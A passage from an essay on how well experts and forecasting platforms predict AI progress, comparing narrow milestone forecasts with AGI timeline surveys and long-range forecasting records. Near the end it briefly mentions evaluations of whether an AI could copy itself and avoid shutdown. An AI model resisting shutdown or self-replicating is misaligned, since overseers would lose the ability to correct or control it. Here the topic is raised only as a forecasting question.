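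Experts seem to expect AI to change the world before it meets the panel's definition of AGI. If we treat the medians as one person's view, the chance of AGI by 2039 is 0.8 × 25%, or 20%. Yet experts on average gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be at least comparable to that of agriculture, which is close to the usual meaning of transformative AI. The first figure comes from medians and the second is an average, so they aren't exactly comparable. But AI could have an enormous impact while still falling short in a few of the occupations that the AGI definition covers. A footnote in the institute's post describes the target differently, as outperforming the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, so readers who rely on it will misunderstand what the panel was forecasting.

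No official source will announce AGI, so the question resolves when more than half of LEAP's panelists agree that it exists. This lets the institute score and reward forecasts even if people never agree on a test for AGI. It also means that panelists are forecasting when most of the panel will agree, so someone who is sure AGI will arrive in 2035 but expects colleagues to take five years to admit it should answer 2040. The answer also depends on who will be on the panel by then, and the institute has planned surveys only until 2028.

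Disagreement about what AI can already do makes such a vote hard to predict. In LEAP's first survey, panelists read scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. One critic put the chance of that much progress at well under one in 1,000. A member of the institute's team replied that some people believed AI had already reached that level in 2025.

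The same question led to the reporting error that the institute later corrected, in which it presented expected shares of the panel as probabilities. An example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 15% to choose it mistakenly if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is

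0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15% = 30%.

The institute penalized squared errors, so her best answer was 30%. If it had penalized absolute errors, her best answer would have been 15%, the share in the likelier case. The same belief of 20% could therefore appear in the results as 30% or 15%, depending on the scoring rule.

The correction couldn't change how people had already understood the question, and at least one superforecaster admitted to having misread it. Critics proposed asking separately for each panelist's own probability and for a prediction of the panel's vote. The institute's researchers defended the original approach as a way to separate a stubborn panelist's own opinion from a forecast of what the other experts will conclude. But a single number can't separate the two, because someone might answer 50% after thinking hard about AI or because they expect the panel to vote at random. The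 AGI question is an improvement, since panelists give the probability of a majority and then a year, but they still aren't asked when they themselves think AGI will exist.

Even if the AGI date perfectly recorded the experts' beliefs, their misses on narrow questions wouldn't show how to correct it. If the 80% time horizon keeps doubling every seven months from its May 2026 level, it will reach 8 hours in early 2027, about three years before the median expert's date. Moving the AGI date three years earlier as well gives 2047. But the same miss can also be measured as a ratio. The experts expected a wait of about four years and it would take less than one, so they would have overestimated the wait by a factor of about five. Dividing the 24-year wait for AGI by five gives the early 2030s.

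The first correction assumes the experts misjudged only the start of the path, and the second assumes they misjudged its speed throughout. Someone who thinks AGI depends on abilities that METR's software tasks don't measure would accept neither correction. LEAP's members revised their long-range views only a little. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, while AI results exceeded their benchmark forecasts, the experts' average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale.

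## Researcher surveys that ask for both milestones and human-level AI

LEAP began only in 2025, so its AGI forecast has a short history. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when they expected human-level AI. It also asked them when AI would reach dozens of specific milestones, such as folding laundry, writing simple Python programs and winning a mathematics competition.

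These surveys allow an unusually direct comparison of narrow and aggregate forecasts because people from one population answered both kinds of question in the same formats. If one kind of forecast turns out worse, it is unlikely to be because a less informed group made it. The oldest milestone forecasts were made ten years ago, long enough to check many of them.

### Respondents and questions

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The 2023 survey was larger than the 2022 survey mainly because it covered six conferences and journals instead of two. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers from the four added venues held similar opinions to the rest, and that most groups responded at similar rates. The mix of respondents still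 matters, because in the first three surveys people who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI much sooner than people who took theirs in North America.

A milestone counts as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not any laboratory wants to. AI Impacts asks about dates in two formats and randomly assigns each respondent to one. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents say in how many years the chance that the milestone is feasible will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years format, they give the chance that it will be feasible within certain periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI, the periods were 10, 20 and 40 years, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

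Either way, each person gives three points on a curve of probability against time. The survey team fits a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times, to each person's points. They then average the curves and report the year in which the average reaches 50% as the headline date.

In the 2023 survey, each respondent dated only four of the 39 milestones. Each milestone therefore received about 250 estimates, enough to judge the accuracy of the group. But four estimates per person are far too few to test whether people who were right about milestones gave different dates for human-level AI.

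### The 2016 milestones, scored in 2023

Levermore, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, scored the 2016 survey's forecasts for 32 milestones six and a half years later (Levermore 2023). He used the median answers in the fixed-probabilities format because even the shortest period in the other format had not yet passed. The survey counted a milestone as feasible if a laboratory could achieve it within a year, so he compared the forecasts for 5.5 years ahead with what AI had publicly achieved by February 2023.

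He estimated that the experts had expected about nine milestones to be feasible, and he judged that AI had reached ten. The ten included writing good Python code, transcribing speech as well as people do, and winning at poker. The experts' Brier score was 0.21, better than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%.

That baseline is easy to beat when two-thirds of the milestones did not happen. A forecaster who gave every milestone a 30% chance, close to the experts' average, would have scored 0.215, almost the same as the experts' unrounded score of 0.2125. The experts were about right on how many milestones AI would reach, but their views on which milestones it would reach barely improved their score.

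Levermore tested the experts' knowledge of particular milestones by randomly shuffling their forecasts among the milestones, which worsened the score to 0.31. He shuffled them only once, and the result was worse than the average of 0.27 across all possible shuffles. About one shuffle in nine scores at least as well as the experts did. The experts probably had some idea of which milestones would come first, but this test is weak evidence for it.

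He also recalculated the score as if the experts had expected every milestone later or sooner. For this he rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability in the survey, so a milestone with a 10% chance after three years and a 50% chance after ten counted as 10% at 5.5 years. He warned that this rounding penalizes the experts unfairly. The last column below instead uses straight lines between each milestone's three points.

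| Forecast dates | Brier score with Levermore's rounding | Brier score with straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times later | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| As the experts gave them | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The rounding made the alternatives look worse without worsening the experts' own score. Many answers were round numbers such as five years, so making every date slightly later pushes a whole group of them past the 5.5-year cut-off. With straight lines, the experts' dates score about as well as dates 20% earlier or later. The results are evidence against much faster progress than the experts expected, but they can't show that the experts had the pace exactly right.

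Deciding which milestones AI had reached also took judgment. Levermore's 90% interval for the true number was 7 to 15, and he thought ten was probably too low, because laboratories may have reached some milestones without publishing the results. If the number was 15, the experts clearly underestimated the pace of progress. He concluded that the result should move sceptics only slightly towards the experts' long-range forecasts, and said it wasn't obvious that accuracy on near-term questions predicts accuracy on distant ones.

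Scoring the forecasts again would be much more informative than Levermore's scoring was, because the median dates for 28 of the 32 milestones had passed by August 2026, compared with eight at Levermore's cut-off.

### Mathematics and laundry

One of the four milestones with a later median date was winning the Putnam competition, a hard annual mathematics contest for undergraduates in North America. In 2016, the median expert gave this a 10% chance of happening within 15 years, by 2031, and a 50% chance within 35 years, by 2051. Another was coming up with and proving theorems good enough for top mathematics journals, which had the longest median on the list, at 50 years.

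In Levermore's scoring, these two were among the experts' best forecasts, because the experts had called both unlikely by 2023 and neither had happened. They look much worse now. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow (Klainerman 2026, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, according to Todd. The survey counts the Putnam milestone as met once a leading laboratory could build a machine that would win, even if nobody enters one. A laboratory whose AI can solve such research problems could almost certainly build one, about 25 years before the median date. The theorem milestone is harder to judge, because it also requires AI to find its own theorems, and people had posed the Millennium problems.

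The experts made the opposite error in robotics, where they expected progress too early. In 2016, the median expert expected machines to fold laundry as well as people within 5.5 years, by early 2022. In February 2023, Levermore judged that they still could not. Eight months later, respondents to the next survey gave laundry folding at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years, so they did not treat it as solved either. The 2016 experts had expected the laundry milestone almost 30 years before the Putnam one. An accurate count of milestones can hide opposite errors like these because they cancel out, as errors on benchmarks and hardware did on Metaculus.

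One forecast in the 2024 survey, whose results AI Impacts published in 2026, was off by more. The survey asked when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Todd gives the median answer as about 2054, which was about 29 years away when the respondents answered in December 2024. The Navier–Stokes solution came 21 months after they answered. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another Millennium problem, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026).

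The forecast still looks too late even if AI did not solve the Riemann hypothesis alone, since Alpöge guided the work. A median of 2054 allowed nearly three decades of improvement after the first such collaborations, and few respondents can have expected to see one within two years. But the two proofs came from the same rapid advance in AI mathematics, so they are closer to one surprise than two.

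Researchers still disagreed widely about this milestone after 2024. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that when LEAP's experts estimated in 2025 the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by 2040, a quarter of them gave about 81% or more and another quarter gave about 30% or less. The median of such a group is a poor measure of how confident its members were.

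HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on whichever task takes longest. Someone who thought mathematics would be the last obstacle, and was wrong about it by 28 years, should now expect HLMI much sooner. Someone who expected the last obstacle to be wiring old houses has less reason to change the date, unless the progress in mathematics came from methods that will also help with robots. HLMI also requires machines to be cheaper than human workers, while a milestone counts as feasible however much it costs. Klainerman writes that the Navier–Stokes solution reportedly took as many as 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing.

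### Two dates for nearly the same event

AI Impacts asks for the date of human-level AI in two ways. One question is about HLMI, which covers every task, and the other is about full automation of labor (FAOL), when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reaches a 50% probability.

| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
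|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Because occupations consist of tasks, FAOL should arrive at the same time as HLMI or soon after. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question. Both groups were large and came from the same survey, so differences between the people can't easily explain the 69-year gap between their forecasts. Differences between the questions must have produced most of it. Physical work can't explain the gap, because both questions include it, whereas LEAP's question about AGI does not.

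Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they point out two differences between the questions. Respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the HLMI question. And before estimating when FAOL would arrive, respondents estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and estimated a date for it too, so they had a specific obstacle in mind when they reached the main question. This would fit the experiments on lists, in which naming the alternatives to an event made it seem less likely. Respondents asked about HLMI may never think of the hardest task, even though the definition of HLMI includes it.

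If so, the longer date might be more carefully considered. But people who have just pictured a single hard-to-automate occupation may also give it too much weight, and the survey results don't show which explanation is right. At least one of the two dates must be wrong by decades.

Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. An area that had come a third of the way in ten years would need another 20 at the same rate. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 for FAOL. Like a composite model, this method starts from something researchers have observed, but each person covers only one area, and human-level AI requires even the slowest area to reach human level. The method also ignores acceleration, although 60% of respondents said progress had been faster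 in the second half of their time in the field and only 17% said the first half.

### Changes from one survey to the next

ChatGPT came out and governments began to discuss regulating AI between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. Over the same period, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date moved 48 years earlier. Both shifts were statistically significant among people who answered in the fixed-probabilities format. The dates for the 32 milestones that appeared in both surveys moved by an average of one year, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later.

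Measuring the shifts in years exaggerates this contrast, because forecasts of distant events can move by more years. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected wait for HLMI fell from about 37 years to 24 and the wait for FAOL from 142 to 93, about 35% in both cases. If a milestone was ten years away in 2022 and its date moved one year earlier, the wait in 2023 was eight years, a drop of 20%. Milestone forecasts were therefore steadier, but not 13 times steadier, and steady forecasts can still be wrong.

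Over a longer period, the two kinds of forecast moved in opposite directions. Grace and colleagues compared 18 milestones with the 2016 survey and found that the dates for 15 had moved later, while the date for HLMI had moved earlier. The method may partly explain this difference. AI Impacts kept every milestone in the survey, even those AI might already have reached, and a gamma curve allows only waiting times above zero. Poker, for example, had a median date of 2019 in the first survey, and Levermore counted it as achieved, but the 2023 method could only give it a date after 2023.

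The 2016 and 2022 surveys also show why an unchanged date can be misleading. The forecast date for HLMI stayed at about 2060, but AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) notes that the expected wait fell from about 45 years to 37. Over those six years, researchers saw events arrive roughly on the schedule they had imagined. Their forecasts shifted suddenly after the 2022 survey.

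### Years or probabilities

In 2023, respondents who answered the HLMI question in the fixed-probabilities format put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who answered in the fixed-years format put it 34 years away. The choice of format therefore changed the date by 17 years, more than the 13-year shift since 2022. The shift was still real, because even 34 years was less than the 37 years from the two formats combined in 2022.

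Answers to narrow questions also depend on whether respondents are asked for a date or a probability. In 2016, AI Impacts asked researchers about AI writing a song good enough for the US top forty. The median respondent asked for a date expected an even chance within ten years, but the median respondent asked for the probability within ten years said 27.5%. For HLMI, the median answers were an even chance within 40 years and a 30% probability within 40 years. The gap in probability was slightly larger for the song (22.5 percentage points) than for HLMI (20 points).

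Levermore checked ten milestones and found that the fixed-years format gave later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier ones for two. When the format does have an effect, it shifts forecasts by fewer years for a milestone than for HLMI. A 20-point gap in probability amounts to four years if someone's probability rises by five points a year, but 20 years if it rises by one point a year.

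Researchers could also use the milestones to decide which format to trust. The ten-year forecasts from 2016 reached their deadline in the summer of 2026, so both formats can now be scored on the same 32 milestones. If one format proved much better calibrated, that would be some reason to prefer it for HLMI as well, though people might be biased differently about events decades away.

### From answers to a headline year

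The same survey answers can produce different headline years, depending on how analysts process them. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the data and put the 50% year at 2073. The earlier method gives 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. His figure falls between them partly because he treats the two questions as different wordings of one question. Quoting only 2047 leaves out the respondents who were asked about occupations.

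Analysts also have to choose a curve to fit to each person's answers. Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 10% chance within 20 years and a 30% chance within 40. The 50% point lies beyond both answers, so it depends on the curve. Fitted through both points, a Weibull curve reaches 50% after 58 years and a lognormal curve after 65. Both are standard choices for waiting times, and the answers give no reason to prefer either.

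Analysts then have to combine the curves. If three researchers give HLMI a 95%, 40% and 20% chance by 2050, the average is 52%, so the headline year, when the combined chance reaches 50%, is about 2050. The median is 40%, which puts the headline year later. People who are nearly certain have more influence on the average than on the median, which doesn't depend on how extreme their answers are.

The 2016 results for FAOL show how much the choice of summary can matter. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median respondent in the fixed-probabilities format gave FAOL a 50% chance by 2116, 100 years after the survey. The combined curve for the same survey reaches 50% in 2136, 20 years later, though some of that difference may come from adding the fixed-years answers.

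Milestone dates go through the same processing, but it can change them less. In 2023, the combined forecast gave 33 of the 39 milestones at least a 50% chance of being reached within ten years. Choosing a different curve for one of these might move its date by a few years, but the answers leave little room to move it by decades.

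## Long-range forecasts and what can be tested early

Researchers expected AI to reach most of AI Impacts' milestones within ten years, and to reach human level much later. If the human-level forecasts turn out to be less accurate, the reason may be that they cover a longer period, not that the question is broader. On other subjects, enough long-range forecasts can now be checked to give some idea of how quickly accuracy falls as the period gets longer.

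### Accuracy over 25 years

In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked professional observers of world politics for the probability of various events within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the full set in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024). Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 judged how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare that it had nuclear weapons. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions.

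The baseline in the table gives every candidate the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so the baseline is hard to beat. The last column is approximate because it uses rounded scores.

| Subject | Years ahead | Share that happened | Brier score, baseline | Brier score, forecasters | Improvement on baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
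| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | none |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.05 | 45% |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.07 | 30% |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 35% |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 35% |
| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 10% |

The forecasters' scores were more than twice as bad at 25 years as at 5. The baseline's scores also got worse, because more countries change in 25 years than in 5, which makes the outcomes less lopsided. Compared with the baseline, the forecasters did better on nuclear weapons at 25 years than at 5. On borders, they kept their advantage over the baseline for ten years but had lost most of it by 25.

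Accuracy depended at least as much on the subject of the forecast as on how many years ahead it was. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, an article on the same forecasts, reports how often people gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that did not. Random guessing would do this half the time. In forecasts about nuclear weapons 25 years ahead, specialists did it 97% of the time and generalists 89%. In forecasts about borders only five years ahead, the figure was 86%.

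These impressive percentages depend on very few events. India, Pakistan and North Korea were the only countries on the list that declared themselves nuclear powers, so forecasters who suspected those three did well. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they concede that they asked easy questions about a placid period. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

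The 1997 group also forecast nuclear war, over periods of up to 100 years. On average, the specialists in nuclear proliferation gave it a 5% chance within ten years and the others gave it 13%. None occurred, so the specialists scored better. But the two groups' averages for the next 100 years were almost the same, at 40% and 42%, so knowing which group did better over ten years didn't help in choosing a 100-year forecast. In the XPT, too, short-run accuracy barely correlated with beliefs about long-run risk.

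Older forecasts are less useful than their number suggests. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that little could be learned from them. Many were too vague to score. For example, a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 didn't explain what would count as one. Few forecasts included probabilities, and almost none included a baseline. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study that aimed to score at least 400 old forecasts, but its method could mark correct forecasts as wrong. A 1975 forecast correctly described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985, but the study marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had them in 1972.

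Muehlhauser also doubts a common claim that expert forecasts decline towards chance within five years. The claim comes from Tetlock's earlier work. According to the figures that Open Philanthropy published with the essay, experts' forecasts in that work had low accuracy even one or two years ahead, accounting for about 16% of the variation in outcomes. For longer forecasts, mostly three to five years ahead, the share fell to about 13%.

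### Accuracy on public platforms

Forecasting websites have far more data, though over shorter periods. Rethink Priorities analysed 47,548 predictions from PredictionBook, a site where anyone can post a question and judge the answer. Surprisingly, the average Brier score improved as the range lengthened, from 0.162 for forecasts less than a year ahead to 0.140 for those more than five years ahead. On 798 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, the pooled forecast's score worsened slightly, from 0.151 at less than a year to 0.169 at the longest range.

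The PredictionBook result probably comes from the questions people asked. People were more confident when forecasting the distant future, and mostly predicted that something would not happen. If everyone had been perfectly calibrated, such forecasts would still have improved the score, from 0.138 at short range to 0.118 at long range. The actual scores were worse than these by nearly the same amount at both ranges (0.024 and 0.022). On any single question, forecasts tend to improve as the deadline approaches.

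On both sites, events happened less often than people expected, and this error was larger for forecasts that looked further ahead. Rethink Priorities fitted a rough correction to the PredictionBook data, which turns 60% into about 41% for forecasts more than five years ahead. Applying this correction to AI without checking it would be a mistake, because forecasters have often made the opposite error about benchmarks. For example, the correction for forecasts one to three years ahead would have lowered the 9.3% probability that XPT superforecasters gave the MATH result to below zero.

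A longer time horizon alone is therefore unlikely to explain a large gap between narrow and aggregate forecasts. The 2021 forecast for MATH missed by 38 percentage points over less than a year, while people forecast nuclear proliferation fairly well over 25 years. However, the forecasters who judged Pakistan's nuclear prospects knew how other countries had acquired nuclear weapons. AGI forecasters have no earlier cases to study, and we can't use data on world politics to measure how much that reduces their accuracy.

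### Old predictions of human-level AI

People have been publishing predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 of these predictions. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint of a range. The predictions were often 50 years apart, which Armstrong and Sotala considered strong evidence that experts were not predicting well.

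They tested two popular suspicions about these dates. The first, known as the Maes-Garreau law, is that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. The data did not support this: of 55 predictions by people whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 fell within five years of the expected death. The second is that people always predict AI about 20 years away, close enough to seem important but too far off for the prediction to be proved wrong soon. They found some support for this, since 21 of the 62 predictions they labelled expert were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 they labelled non-expert. They concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert ones.

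That conclusion came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than on something like a model or an argument. An expert who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and three others were in both groups. Sotala (2016) acknowledged the error and said it was found thanks to the open data.

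Armstrong then divided the predictors again, and the groups looked quite different.

| Group | Predicted AI 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, so the percentages are rough. Armstrong still saw a preference for forecasts of 10 to 25 years in every group except "others". But people who choose to work on AGI probably expected it sooner before they entered the field, so their early dates do not necessarily result from expertise. People who volunteer a date in public may also be unusual. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* reports that surveys give dates about a decade later than public statements do.

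The data also needed cleaning. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version with 65 predictions instead of 95, in which the median date was still 2030 but the mean moved from 2040 to 2046. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports that predictions made before and after 2000 look similar. All six predictions made before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away, while the median for the whole set was 30 years. These early optimists are well remembered, but respondents to a larger survey from the period were less optimistic.

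Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions whose dates had already passed resembled the rest, and suggested that newer ones might have the same faults. The comparison is weaker evidence against the newer predictions than it seems, because human-level AI had not arrived by 2012. Every prediction that had come due by then was therefore too early, and one for 2040 could not yet be proved wrong, however poor its reasoning.

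The list is still long. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* includes the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's forecast that machines would do any human work by 1985, I. J. Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Moravec's date of 2010. *2025 in AI predictions* adds recent ones. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, defining it as an algorithm that proves theorems in a proof assistant as well as he does. The company missed that date, and he moved it to 2026. AI elsewhere has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in the proof assistant Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). A system has therefore probably met his standard for proving theorems, but few people would call that AGI.

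More forecasts reach their deadlines at the end of December 2026. Elon Musk predicted that an AI smarter than any human at anything would arrive in 2025 or, if not then, "next year for sure". David Patterson saw "zero chance" that AI would not be able to do all jobs by the end of 2026. With less than four weeks left, Patterson's forecast is very unlikely to come true, if only because AI would have to be able to do physical jobs too.

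*2025 in AI predictions* finds that most predictions about 2025 overestimated AI, whereas Todd finds that almost everyone underestimated it. Both can be right, because they looked at different people. Those who make striking public predictions about the next year tend to expect the most from AI, while Todd concentrated on panels and experienced forecasters.

Scoring forecasts only at the deadline can also hide which one was closer to the actual date. The commentator Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that a model in OpenAI's o-series would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. None did, so his forecast received a Brier score of 0.36, where lower is better. A researcher who agreed with the median date of 2054 in AI Impacts' survey would have given 2025 a very low probability and scored close to zero. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution eight months after McLau's deadline and about 28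 years before the survey's median date.

### The drift test

A forecast's history can reveal some errors before AGI arrives. Suppose Maria gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2035. She sees a 30% chance of a major advance next year, which would raise her forecast to 61%. Without one, she would lower it to 31%. On average, she expects her forecast next year to be

0.3 × 61% + 0.7 × 31% = 40%.

If the average came to 50%, Maria would already have reason to say 50% today. The drift test checks for violations of this rule. A forecast can follow the rule even when a fall is more likely than a rise. Maria's forecast will probably fall next year, but the less likely rise would be larger.

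The rule applies to probabilities, so a median date can move in a predictable direction without any error. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, given that it hasn't already arrived, the median wait is always about 13.5 years. Each year without AGI moves the median date one year later, and a forecaster can be 95% sure in advance that this will happen. Someone who always puts AI 20 years away is even being consistent if they think its chance of arriving is always about 3.4% a year. A long slide towards earlier dates is harder to excuse this way, because the passage of time would normally push the date later.

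Forecasters can also revise too much. If a forecast starts at probability p and the forecaster uses evidence well, the squares of all the revisions until the question resolves add up on average to p(1 − p). For a forecast that starts at 20%, that is 0.16. A forecaster who moves from 20% to 60%, back to 20% and then to 60% again has already reached 0.48, three times the expected total. Because this is an average, a single forecast with large swings could still be a fair response to unusually dramatic news.

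Metaculus has two main AGI questions, and the forecasts on both have changed a great deal. The easier one asks about a single system that can, among other things, solve the math section of the SAT from a picture and explore every room in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Its pooled forecast was 2050 in early 2020 and later fell from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. Before that fall, it had dropped to 2032 in August 2020 and risen to 2047 by October 2021.

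The forecast date for the harder question, which was April 2030 in late 2026, has not moved steadily either. The third value below comes from a Metaculus listing saved no later than April 2026.

| Date of forecast | Pooled date for AGI | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2031 | 6 to 7 years |
| End of October 2025 | June 2033 | 7 to 8 years |
| By April 2026 | August 2032 | 6 to 7 years |
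| Late 2026 | April 2030 | 3 to 4 years |

The forecast date for AGI had moved much earlier by December 2024. Over the next ten months it moved about two years later, contrary to what extrapolating the earlier trend would have predicted. A previous extrapolation, based on forecasts from 2022 onwards, was further off. The date in those forecasts was moving 16 years earlier each year, which implied that AGI would arrive on 31 October 2023. Most of that movement came from one sharp drop in early 2022.

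Even if a forecaster's predicted date moved earlier with every update, that would be weak evidence of carelessness. Careful forecasters can make a run of such revisions because AI progress surprises them. Suppose 20% of them do, compared with 40% of forecasters who are slow to accept new evidence (made-up figures). Seeing that run would double the odds that a forecaster is slow to accept evidence. Seeing it in a thousand forecasters would add little more, because they all watched the same models come out. The 13-year drop in AI Impacts' HLMI date between 2022 and 2023 also adds little, because ChatGPT surprised the survey's respondents too.

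Some apparent drift in forecasts comes from comparing different statistics. After the AI Futures Project published a new model, the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post* and other newspapers compared its median dates with 2027, the most likely year in *AI 2027*. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that the forecasters' medians had been later than 2027 from the start, so the comparison exaggerated how far their views had moved. The project admits that it had not displayed the old medians prominently.

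### Near-term questions about a distant risk

Drift can suggest that a forecaster is slow to learn, but it can't show which of two opposing forecasters is right. A question that resolves soon would help with that if its answer would change the two forecasters' minds about the distant future. Forecasters call this kind of question a crux.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute describes a search for cruxes in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 22 people who disagreed about the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, found through Open Philanthropy staff and the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the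 project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read, debated each other and proposed questions, most of which would resolve by 2030.

Discussion barely narrowed the gap between the groups. The median sceptic's forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the median concerned participant's from 25% to 20%. Some of this change was unrelated to the debate, since three of six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited the attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after GPT-4. Karger and colleagues report a similar result from the earlier XPT, where four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, did not materially change either side's views.

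The groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle. The institute then calculated how much each crux could be expected to narrow the disagreement. This is consistent with the drift rule, because the rule only prevents people from expecting their own forecast to move in a particular direction. They can still expect someone else's to. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 1%, and would raise that to 5.5% if an AI showed some dangerous ability by 2030 and lower it to 0.5% otherwise. The sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI will show the ability by then, so the average is still 1%. A concerned participant who puts that chance at 60% expects the sceptic's forecast to move to 3.5% on average.

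The best crux for bringing the two groups together was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar organisation would find that an AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Several cruxes together might narrow it more, but the institute did not ask how their answers were related, and a second sign of dangerous abilities would probably change people's minds less than the first.

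A question with a small expected effect can still have an answer that would change some people's forecasts substantially. The institute gives the example of a concerned participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of some reassuring result at 20%. That result would lower the participant's forecast to 6.2%, while not seeing it would raise the forecast only to 29.7%. For at least half of each group, some question was at least 5% to 10% as informative as learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen.

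Near-term economic effects and progress on many AI capabilities, the subjects of much narrow forecasting, did not seem to be strong cruxes. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about whether researchers could make AI pursue the goals its designers intended, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and AI that visibly sought power. Both groups would also learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds. Relying on this is risky because a community could then shift its views with little new evidence about AI.

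The project asked about catastrophe, so its 5% may not apply to disagreements about when AGI will arrive. The two groups hardly disagreed about whether it would come this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. They disagreed much more about what would follow. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. Most of the project's questions resolve in 2030, and the institute leaves open how much the side that does better on them should be trusted about 2100.

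## Extrapolating trends in compute, benchmarks and task length

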